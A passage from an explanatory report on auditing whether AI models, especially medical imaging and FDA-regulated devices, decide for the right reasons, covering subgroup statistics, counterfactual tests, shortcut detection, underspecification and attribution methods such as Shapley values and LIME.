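or about 9 percentage points. If the device catches 36 of the 40, its true sensitivity in this group could plausibly be anything from 81% to 99%. (A method that is more accurate for small samples gives 77% to 96%.) Healthy patients don't help here, so a subgroup of 4,000 people with a disease that affects 1% of them is still a sample of 40.

Suppose the reviewer objects if the device misses 8 or more of the 40. A device that really has 90% sensitivity will fail this test about 4% of the time, which seems acceptable. The table shows how often the reviewer would catch a less sensitive device.

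| True sensitivity in the subgroup | Expected misses out of 40 | Chance of 8 or more misses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 4% |
| 85% | 6 | 24% |
| 80% | 8 | 56% |

So a device could miss twice as many patients in this group as in others and still have a 44% chance of passing. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require 138 diseased patients, and reducing it to 3 points would require 384. For a disease that affects 1% of people, finding 384 cases means screening about 38,400 people from that group, unless the manufacturer seeks out patients who already have a diagnosis.

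Testing more subgroups creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If the reviewer applied the same rule to 20 separate groups of 40, a device that worked equally well in all of them would still fail in at least one group 58% of the time. It therefore makes sense to choose the important groups before seeing the results and to concentrate on finding enough patients for those, because "no significant difference" in a small subgroup is very weak evidence that the device works equally well there.

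### How much testing authorised devices have had

Public documents suggest that many devices have had much less testing than this. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the FDA's summaries for 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that the manufacturer had not done one for another 218 (24%). Of the 505, only 41 (8%) had a study identified as prospective, meaning that researchers planned it before collecting the data, and 12 (2.4%) had a randomised one. The summaries gave results by sex for 145 of the 505 (29%) and by age for 117 (23%).

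Lin and colleagues (2025) found similar gaps in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023. The summaries left out the study design for 323 of them. Of the other 368 devices, 53 (14%) had prospective studies and 6 had randomised trials. The summaries lacked demographic information for more than 95% of the 691 devices.

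The best-known count of testing sites comes from *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu and colleagues, 2021), which covered 130 devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 93 of them, it found no public report of testing at more than one site. It also found that 126 had only retrospective studies, which use existing data.

All these researchers worked from public summaries, and FDA reviewers see much more. A manufacturer may have tested at six hospitals without the summary mentioning it, so the true figures are probably better. Still, a hospital deciding whether to buy a device usually has only the public record. According to the trade publication Medical Device Network, many AI devices on the American market have also been tested mainly retrospectively or against fixed benchmarks, methods the FDA does not regard as designed to predict how a device will behave in practice.

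### The FDA's proposals for generative devices

Devices that generate text are harder to test because patients can type almost anything, and no manufacturer can collect a representative sample of those inputs. On 18 August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper on the problem, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change, but Taylor reports that drafting guidance on generative AI is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

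The FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment modelled on the way medicine trains and licenses doctors. Examiners can't test doctors on every patient they will meet, so they test a range of skills and infer the rest. A manufacturer would first benchmark its device on large numbers of standard tests outside the clinic, then put it through clinical confirmation under more realistic conditions. It would test the finished product, because a language model may behave differently once it is built into a device. Devices that act more independently, or whose errors could do more harm, would need more evidence.

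The FDA's discussion paper proposes ten benchmarking elements, and a manufacturer would use those relevant to its device. The first two columns below follow the account in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares submissions for manufacturers. This report adds the last column, which sorts the tests by what they could reveal about what a model's decision is based on.

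| Element | What the tests cover | What they probe |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Sending patients for urgent care too late, too often or not often enough | Answers as a case develops |
| Staying within scope | Manipulative prompts, drift in long conversations, refusing too much | Answers under pressure |
| Uncertainty and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information | Answers and stated confidence |
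| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, drug interactions, special populations | Answers only |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, range of diagnoses considered, settling on one too early | Visible steps |
| Calculation | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values | Answers only |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive language | Answers only |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, changed order of information | Whether irrelevant changes alter answers |
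| Subgroup performance | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy | Answers only, by group |
| Agentic competence | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, asking a human before irreversible steps | Visible steps |

All ten elements test the model's behaviour, not the calculations inside it. The tests of information gathering and agentic competence come closest to examining how a device reaches its answer, because the tester can see what it asked and did. But a device could ask all the right questions and then base its advice on something else. Robustness tests can show that a device depends on something irrelevant, such as which symptom the patient mentions first. They are less likely to catch a shortcut based on the facts of the case, because rewording a case doesn't change its facts.

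Innolitics lists five forms that clinical confirmation could take, in order of increasing rigour. A retrospective evaluation runs the device on stored data from real patients. In shadow deployment, the device runs alongside live care, but staff don't see its output. The manufacturer could also have trained actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge the device's answers to real cases, or run a prospective study. The FDA doesn't think every device needs a prospective study, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) also notes.

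These methods differ in how well they could reveal a shortcut. Shadow deployment in an emergency department would probably have exposed the chest-drain problem, because the network would have been tested on patients who had not yet been treated. Asking clinicians to judge the answers would be less useful, since a correct answer looks the same whether or not the network used a shortcut.

Showing that test data is independent of training data is also harder for these devices. A company building on another firm's language model may not know whether the test questions appeared in that model's training data. According to Innolitics, the discussion paper lists this problem, known as contamination, among the weaknesses of public benchmarks. The FDA is considering whether independent third parties could run some of the tests or maintain the test data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public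 Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That would help if the third party kept the questions secret. The FDA also suggests that developers of the underlying models could confidentially file details of their training data with the agency. Filing would be voluntary, though, and the discussion paper acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose these details.

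A manufacturer can avoid some of these difficulties by limiting what the language model decides. Innolitics describes UpDoc, a device the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. A reviewer can read such a protocol much as a bank validator reads a scorecard.

### Objections to the proposals

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to general "competency". The Chamber, which represents businesses including device manufacturers, wants tests of the particular tasks a device will perform, so that the results show where the device is reliable.

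This is a serious objection. Examiners can infer a lot from a medical student's answers because they have long experience of how people learn medicine, and someone who can explain a rare drug interaction can nearly always convert milligrams to grams. Language models have different patterns of strengths and weaknesses, so a model's good exam answers are weaker evidence of how it would answer other questions. But if all the cases in a narrow test come from one source, a model can pass by relying on a shortcut in that source. A broader set of tests is more likely to include a case where the shortcut fails.

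The Chamber also complains that the FDA gives no clear criteria for rating a device's independence or the harm it could do, so two manufacturers might rate similar devices differently. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), another legal analysis, notes that the FDA hasn't explained how manufacturers should set the design requirements that determine a passing score, and that sample sizes remain unsettled. With only 40 patients, even a well-chosen passing score won't reliably separate a good device from a bad one.

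Others disagree about who should be responsible and when. According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), groups representing healthcare providers want developers held accountable for a device's safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate it. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, which would reduce its clients' costs before launch. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar flexibility before but has been reluctant to use it.

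### Shortcuts that exist at every hospital

The main weakness of external validation is that a shortcut passes the test if it also works at the new hospital. In the earlier scanner example, the second hospital might also send most of its sick patients to one scanner that leaves the same mark. If the mark matches the diagnosis on 93% of scans there, the model that relies on the mark will again beat the model that detects the disease, which is right on 90%. Testing at ten more hospitals that use their scanners the same way would make the wrong model look more trustworthy.

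Hospitals often share such habits because they have similar reasons for them. Staff everywhere use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to move, and portable images look different from those taken in the radiology department. A network could use that difference as a sign of serious illness in almost any hospital. Chest drains are also standard treatment in many countries, so a test set from a hospital abroad could contain just as many of them. The dangerous asthma rule would also have fit the records of another hospital that treated asthma patients just as urgently.

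A manufacturer can improve the test by choosing hospitals for their differences. It could look for one that also uses portable machines for healthy patients, or collect images of seriously ill people from ordinary machines. But someone must already suspect the portable machine to do this, so external validation loses its main advantage, which is catching shortcuts nobody had thought of. If all the available hospitals use portable machines mainly for seriously ill patients, testing at another one won't help, and the auditor will have to change the images.

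## Changing one feature of the input

An auditor who suspects that the model in the earlier example relies on the scanner mark can add or remove the mark on an existing scan, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. This is called a counterfactual test. The patient's condition is the same in both versions, so a model that detects the disease should give both the same answer. The test doesn't require scans from another hospital. It also works on cases that nobody can label, because the auditor doesn't need to know whether the patient is ill.

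### How the test works

The auditor names a suspect cue, collects some cases, changes the cue in each one and records how far the model's output moves. But pasting anything into an image can disturb a neural network, even a plain grey patch. The auditor therefore also makes an irrelevant change of the same size to each case, and subtracts its effect:

effect of the cue = (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*x*ᵢ′) − *f*(*x*ᵢ)] − (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*x*ᵢ″) − *f*(*x*ᵢ)].

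Here *f* is the model's output, *x*ᵢ is one of the *n* original cases, *x*ᵢ′ is the same case with the cue changed, and *x*ᵢ″ is the same case with the irrelevant change. Suppose a model gives these probabilities of disease for four scans that had no mark:

| Scan | Original | Mark added | Blank patch added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 62% | 12% |
| 2 | 20% | 74% | 19% |
| 3 | 5% | 45% | 8% |
| 4 | 15% | 69% | 19% |
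| Average | 12.5% | 62.5% | 14.5% |

Adding the mark raises the average by 50 points and adding a blank patch raises it by 2, so the effect of the mark is 48 points.

A real test needs more scans than this, and the auditor should look at individual changes as well as the average. If a cue raised half the predictions by 30 points and lowered the other half by 30, the average change would be zero even though the model depended heavily on the cue. A model that gives every patient the same probability would also pass, so it helps to include some changes that *should* alter the output.

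### COVID-19 models that relied on side markers

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and investigated what the networks had learned.

Their first data set copied the ones those teams had used. The X-rays without COVID-19 were the NIH collection described earlier, and the 408 with it came from a public archive that volunteers had assembled from journal figures and websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. The second data set came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, which seemed safer, but its two groups of X-rays still came from different periods. The 96,270 without COVID-19 came from one hospital, and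 the 1,596 with it came from several.

Networks trained on the first data set did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on Spanish images and badly on the other set, so collecting everything in one region hadn't solved the problem. The researchers checked other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem. The original networks still had it when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, which makes it unlikely that the Spanish cases were just harder to see.

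Radiographers put a small marker, often an L or R, on an X-ray to show which side of the body is which. The style of marker differed between the sources of the X-rays, and heat maps of the pixels that influenced the network often highlighted it. DeGrave and colleagues therefore swapped the markers on two X-rays, one from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. The network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient (a change in log odds of −5.63) and rose by a factor of about a million for the uninfected one (+13.85). A rise that large would turn a one-in-a-million chance into roughly 50%.

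For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as the marker. If *r* of *n* random swaps have a larger effect than the marker, the *p*-value is

*p* = (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

For the infected patient, *p* was about 0.001, so none of the random patches had as large an effect, while for the uninfected patient it was 0.005, so four did. The researchers also moved an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images. This multiplied the odds by about 700, again with *p* = 0.005.

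These figures describe individual images, so they don't measure the average effect of markers. But no doctor would want a marker to have such an effect on even one patient.

### Using generated images to find cues

Researchers could test the markers and the shoulders only after someone thought to check them. To look for cues more broadly, DeGrave and colleagues trained image-generating networks to turn an X-ray without COVID-19 into one that could pass for an image from the COVID-19 collection, and the reverse. One network altered the image while another tried to distinguish the result from real examples. A further network had to turn the altered image back into the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes.

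The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. They also added and removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably changed their diagnoses when given the altered images, so these changes covered most of what the classifiers used. But because the generators made several changes at once, the test couldn't show which ones mattered. The marker swap was still necessary to isolate one cue.

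The study also has direct evidence for the weakness of external validation described in the last section. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the chest (the "projection"), and these networks still worked well at new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a classifier can gain accuracy in both by recognising men. The position of the patient's shoulders also differed in similar ways in the two data sets.

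DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but it goes a little beyond the evidence. The networks lost half of their performance at new hospitals, and some of the rest could have come from recognising sex or projection. But a COVID-19 classifier doesn't necessarily use sex just because a network can learn to recognise it. The evidence is better for shoulder position, because moving the shoulders changed the diagnosis.

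*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, later used generated images to show how a picture of the skin would have to change for a classifier to change its answer when telling melanoma from conditions that resemble it. Dermatologists then described the differences in medical terms. According to Stanford HAI, the five classifiers included both academic and commercial ones. They relied partly on patterns of pigment that dermatologists also use, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. The dermatologists were essential because a program that compares images registers a change in pigment or in colour balance only as changed pixels.

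### Covering the relevant part of the image

An auditor who can't name a suspect cue but knows where the proper evidence is can cover that evidence and see whether the model still works. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues did this in *Mask of Truth* (2025), using 93,203 chest X-rays from the Valencia hospital that supplied DeGrave's COVID-free images. They trained separate networks on whole images, images with the lungs blacked out, and images with everything except the lungs blacked out. For each kind of masking, they used both the exact outline of the lungs and a rectangle around them.

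Networks trained with the whole rectangle missing still achieved an AUC of at least 0.74 on each of five conditions. For pneumonia, a simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the image's projection got 0.60, so the rest of the image must have contained more information than those three facts. These results prove that other cues were available, but not that networks trained on whole images use them. More worryingly, networks trained on whole images did better with the lungs covered than with only the lungs visible.

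Some of that may be legitimate, because two of the five conditions can remain visible when only the lungs are missing. One is an enlarged heart, and the other is fluid around the lungs, which an exact outline of the lungs may leave out. To check, the researchers asked a radiology resident to diagnose masked images. The resident found 2 of the 35 instances of the five conditions in images without the relevant region, and one of those was an enlarged heart. The networks were evidently using something that a trained person doesn't recognise as a sign of these conditions.

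The same test gave a misleadingly good result for glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors look at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and compare its size with that of the hollow in its centre. Networks did well when given only the disc (AUC 0.78) and poorly when the disc was masked (0.58 or 0.44, depending on the mask), as they should. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area for only one class of patients, the AUC of the disc-only networks reached 1.0. The networks were sensitive to disc size, which isn't a sign of glaucoma by itself.

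### Testing the data before there is a model

A network can only learn a shortcut that is in its training data, so an auditor can also check the data directly. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) did this for contrast and sharpness, which vary with a hospital's equipment and software. These variations are difficult to remove because disease also appears on an X-ray as differences in contrast.

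Their "detective" is a network that can recognise only one shortcut. They split 46,894 normal X-rays at random into two equal groups and changed the sharpness of one. A network trained to tell the groups apart could learn only sharpness, because none of the patients had a disease to detect. They made a detective for contrast in the same way.

The researchers then tested each detector twice. The first test used COVID-19 data from a health system where the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and period, so a detector should be unable to tell the two groups apart. The AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. For the second test, the researchers added the shortcut to one of the groups, and the detectors separated the two groups perfectly.

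They then tried the certified detectives on other collections. On COVIDx, a widely used public data set, the sharpness detective separated COVID-19 images from the rest with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detective with 0.81, although neither had learned anything about COVID-19. On three collections that medical professionals had assembled, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

The warning about COVIDx was accurate. A COVID-19 network trained on it had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test data but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. A network trained on the data from the first exam had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test data and 0.75 to 0.79 on the other collections. Contrast and sharpness may not fully explain the COVIDx network's failure, though, because COVIDx could contain other shortcuts. A data set that passes both detectives may also contain another kind of shortcut.

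### Equal scores, different models

Two networks trained on the same data may learn different rules. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. The random numbers used at the start of training can affect which of these models the developers get.

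One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Suppose *β* is the rate at which an infected person infects others early on, and *D* is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

*β* − 1/*D*.

We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not the two numbers separately. For instance, *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does *β* = 0.7 with *D* = 2. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and less than 5% in the second. More early case counts would hardly help us choose between them.

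D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by training each one several times with different random numbers and then applying stress tests. Each stress test checks for a behaviour the application requires. Some compare patient groups or use data from a new source, like the medical tests described earlier. The scores of ten networks that detect eye disease in diabetics varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. There were fewer images from the unfamiliar camera, but that would not explain all of the extra variation.

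Other stress tests change individual inputs. One tested networks that predict kidney injury from hospital records. Staff usually take routine blood samples in the morning, so a sample at another time may mean that somebody is already worried about the patient. A network could use the sample's timing as a shortcut, which might fail at a hospital with different routines. The researchers shifted the times in the records and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. Fifteen networks with similar scores on the original records all did worse on the changed ones, but by different amounts. Two networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training mostly changed their decisions at different points in patients' records.

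The researchers also trained 100 versions of a language model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all of them were right 96.0–96.5% of the time. They then changed the pronoun's gender and measured how much this changed each version's tendency to link the pronoun to a given profession. The correlation between these changes and the real share of women in each profession varied from 0.26 to 0.51 across the versions.

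Removing the scanner mark would have reduced accuracy at the first hospital. With an underspecified model, developers may be able to remove a shortcut without losing accuracy. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney model trained without time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test. Underspecification also means that a stress test result applies only to the network tested, so a manufacturer that retrains its device, even on the same data, needs to repeat the test.

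### Sensitivity and scenario tests in banks

Bank validators similarly run sensitivity tests, in which they change one input and see how much the prediction changes. For the scorecard described earlier, changing "no missed payment" to "missed payment" would raise every applicant's score by 20 points. A validator could therefore find the wrong sign by submitting pairs of invented applications, even if the vendor kept the scorecard secret.

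Income should affect a credit score, so the validator needs some idea of which direction the score should move and by how much. This makes the result harder to judge than in the X-ray case, where a side marker should have no effect.

Economic inputs also tend to move together, so raising unemployment to 10% while leaving house prices and interest rates unchanged may describe an economy that will never exist. A scenario test changes several inputs at once to represent something like a recession. If predicted defaults hardly rise, the model was probably trained only on good years. But the bank can't use the test to find the correct number of defaults, because nobody knows how many borrowers would default in an imaginary recession.

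Bank supervisors also use the term "stress test" for an exercise that estimates whether a whole bank could survive a hypothetical recession. If the exercise relies on a model that predicts well for the wrong reasons, the result can be falsely reassuring.

These methods would probably have missed the main problem with the subprime mortgage models. The models had no input for how carefully a lender checked borrowers, so a validator could not have tested the effect of changing it.

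### Repeats and close variants

Users of current language models often find that a small change to a question changes the answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how often this happens with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three variants that differ in features such as names, word order or layout. The researchers ran 18 models six times on each question.

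The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would give 16 correct answers in a row, four to each of the four versions of a question. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

A drop like this can occur without a bad ground. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was wrong on 2.2% of single tries. It got 16 in a row right 92.4% of the time, compared with the 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70% expected if its errors were independent, because the errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions they failed every time, and the rest from questions they sometimes got right.

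A model that lacked an ability should tend to fail all four versions together. But among the top 12 models, failing one version only weakly predicted failing the others. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Models failed that version in 78 of 108 runs, and failed the other three 11 times in total. Something about that version clearly matters, but the versions can differ in several ways at once, so the scores aren't enough to identify the cause. An auditor could find it by changing one difference at a time.

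The best evidence that the model relied on the wrong grounds comes from the roughly 8% of wrong answers in which it accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed. This is a counterfactual test in reverse, since the answer should have changed and didn't. Most wrong answers (73%) were mistakes about what was in a picture. These percentages are approximate because another AI model sorted the errors.

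The questions also don't represent everyday use, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed. A perfect score wouldn't prove that a model answers for the right reasons, because a shortcut can still work after a question is reworded, as with the FDA's proposed robustness tests. Researchers can test for one particular influence on a language model by adding a hint to the prompt and leaving the rest unchanged.

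### Where the method breaks down

Most of these tests require the auditor to already suspect a particular feature. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to remove side markers from COVID-19 data by cutting out everything except the lungs. Other shortcuts remained inside the lungs, and the network's nearly perfect performance didn't carry over to real clinical data. Generated images can reveal cues that nobody had considered, but a person still has to notice them and recognise that the model shouldn't rely on them.

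The altered input may also be unlike any the model will receive in practice. For example, a model's output for a chest X-ray with the lungs blacked out may reveal little about how it handles normal X-rays. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, propose a less drastic test that keeps the lungs and varies what surrounds them. Image generators can also make much more natural changes. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell artificial retinal images from real ones.

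However, it isn't enough for an artificial image to look real to a person. Zhang and colleagues tried their detectives on convincing artificial chest X-rays, and the contrast detective separated them from real ones almost perfectly. A classifier might react to that difference in contrast instead of the change the auditor meant to make.

Sometimes auditors can't change a cue without also changing real evidence. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that kidney function varies over the day and that the blood tests they removed contained some medical information. Some of a sound model's predictions might therefore have changed too.

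Finally, one cue can mask the effect of removing another. Suppose a model predicts disease whenever an image has either the scanner mark or the border typical of a portable machine. If an image has both, removing just one doesn't change the prediction, so the auditor might wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. Adding the mark to an image that has neither cue would reveal that the model uses it, which is a good reason to test adding cues as well as removing them. But a different model might respond only when both cues are present, and then adding one to an image with neither would have no effect.

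Retraining the model without the suspect cue can also fail, because the model can use a related cue instead, as in the earlier case of asthma and wheezing. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from gene variants. Some variants nearly always occur together, and the models differed in which variant represented each such group. The choice made little difference to accuracy on British participants, but accuracy on other participants varied much more.

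Testing cues in combination solves this in principle, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty suspect cues form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in total.

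## Scoring which inputs drove a decision

A counterfactual test can only check a feature that the auditor has thought of. Attribution methods score how much each input contributed to a single decision, so the auditor can look at the highest scores without suspecting a particular feature in advance. Researchers use these scores to look for shortcuts in medical imaging models, and American lenders use them to tell applicants why they didn't get a loan.

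### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

One widely used method of calculating the scores comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members when some of them are worth more together than separately. Here the members are the inputs, and the earnings are the difference between the model's prediction for the applicant and the prediction it would make without any information about the applicant.

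Suppose a credit model uses only income and postcode, and gives one applicant these predictions:

| Information supplied | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Income only | 0.14 |
| Postcode only | 0.22 |
| Both | 0.30 |

Supplying the income first raises the prediction by 0.04 (from 0.10 to 0.14). Supplying it after the postcode raises the prediction by 0.08 (from 0.22 to 0.30). The Shapley value of income is the average of the two, 0.06. For the postcode, the increases are 0.12 and 0.16, so its value is 0.14. The two values add up to 0.20, the full increase in the prediction from 0.10 to 0.30.

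With *n* inputs, the value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

summed over every set *S* of the other inputs. Here *v*(*S*) is the prediction when the model has only the inputs in *S*, |*S*| is the number of inputs in that set, and the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*. Twenty inputs form more than a million sets, so programs such as SHAP, the best known, usually estimate the values or use shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

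Averaging over orders helps when one cue masks the effect of removing another, as described in the last section. If an image has two cues and either alone is enough for the diagnosis, the Shapley value gives each half of the credit, because the cue added first gets all the credit in that order and each cue comes first in half of the orders.

### How a validator reads the scores

In the credit example, the validator would see that the prediction is 20 percentage points above the starting figure and that the postcode accounts for 14 of them. That is a large share for an input that doesn't describe the applicant's own finances. The postcode might stand for local unemployment, the habits of one branch, or race. The validator can't tell which from the scores, because they describe the model and not the borrowers.

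If the bank withheld the postcode, the prediction would fall by 0.16, from 0.30 to 0.14. This drop is larger than the postcode's Shapley value of 0.14 because the two inputs together add 0.04 more than they do separately, and the Shapley value splits this extra amount equally between them.

The validator also needs to know how the program handled missing information, because a model built for two inputs can't run on one. The program fills in the missing input with values from other applicants and averages the predictions. It can take these values from all applicants or only from similar ones. Suppose another model ignores income. It predicts 0.25 for poor postcodes and 0.05 for the rest, half of all applicants live in each kind of postcode, and 80% of people with low incomes live in the poor ones. For a low-income applicant from a poor postcode, the first method gives income a score of 0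 and the postcode 0.10. The second gives them 0.03 and 0.07, because a low income alone makes a poor postcode more likely and so raises the average prediction from 0.15 to 0.21. The second method gives a score to an input that the model never uses. The first avoids this, but it may test the model on unrealistic applicants, such as someone with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage.

Even so, auditors can use the scores to find a wrong sign in a model that nobody can read. In the scorecard described earlier, a missed payment added 20 points, and 8.34% of past borrowers had missed one, so the average borrower got 1.7 points from that question. The attribution for someone who had missed a payment would be 20 − 1.7, or about +18 points. A validator who saw this would have good reason to check the paper files.

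### Explanations that exposed a shortcut

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced another attribution method, LIME. It hides random groups of words or image patches and records the model's output each time. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the versions closest to the original most heavily. The sum's weights show which words or patches mattered for that decision.

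"Why Should I Trust You?" tests an explanation method called LIME on a program that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program was right for 94% of test messages, but the explanations pointed to words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, the program's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words did worse on the old test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). People with no expertise in machine learning were good at picking the better version after seeing explanations of both.

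In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to distinguish wolves from huskies. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, so the model learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the model misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing which parts of the images had driven the predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

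This is a large change, but the test was fairly easy. The two errors were a strong hint, and nearly half the students had thought of snow without seeing any explanation. The study also had no comparison group that answered the same questions twice without explanations. Anyone can tell that snow isn't part of a wolf, but a shortcut in a medical image may be much harder to recognise.

### Grouping heat maps

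For images, a program usually colours each pixel by its score to make a heat map. Some heat maps show the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others divide the output itself among the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, works backwards from the output, dividing the score at each layer among the units that contributed to it, until the pixels' scores add up to the output. These methods can disagree, because a network may depend heavily on a pixel even if changing it slightly makes no difference. Both show where the important pixels are, but not what about them matters. If the heat map highlights the lungs, the network may be responding to disease or just to the contrast of the image.

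*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation on the horse classifier mentioned earlier. The heat maps were often brightest over a source tag in the lower left corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. For a neural network trained on the same task, they were brightest over the horse and rider. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the first classifier's decision but hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the first classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

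Inspecting thousands of heat maps one by one would take too long, so the researchers wrote a program that shrinks them all to the same size and groups similar ones. It produced four groups for the horse pictures. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other surroundings in another, and on the tag in the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures.

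The program also found a cue that people had missed when they inspected the heat maps themselves. The neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make pictures square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. This is the best evidence here that attribution can reveal a cue nobody suspected, although a person still had to look at the group and work out what its members had in common.

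*Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to removing shortcuts. The researchers' software groups explanations of the network's decisions, and an expert decides which groups show a shortcut. The software then finds more examples with the same cue, and the researchers adjust the network to rely on it less. They tested the procedure on skin photographs, images of the gut, chest X-rays and heart recordings. Some shortcuts were already in the data, such as rulers beside malignant skin lesions, and the researchers planted others. Grouping ordinary heat maps was enough to find a black circle that was always in the same place. The rulers could be anywhere in the image, so finding them required scores for the network's internal features.

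The table shows the accuracy of one type of network before and after the most successful correction. For the last two columns, the researchers added the planted cue to images from every category, so it no longer indicated the right answer.

| Images | Planted cue | Before, ordinary images | Before, cue added | After, cue added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Black circle | 87% | 28% | 76% |
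| Gut | Timestamp | 97% | 62% | 96% |
| Chest X-rays | Extra brightness | 81% | 44% | 79% |

Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed after correction, at 86%, 97% and 82%. The gap between 86% and 76% for skin lesions suggests that the network still relied somewhat on the circle. Because the cues were planted, the researchers also knew what to remove and how to check that it was gone.

Pahde and colleagues point out that looking for unusual groups can miss a shortcut that dominates a network's decisions, because it may not look unusual. In their experiments, the timestamp didn't always stand out. Removing a shortcut can also damage legitimate evidence that the network represents in a similar way.

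### Heat maps that ignored the network

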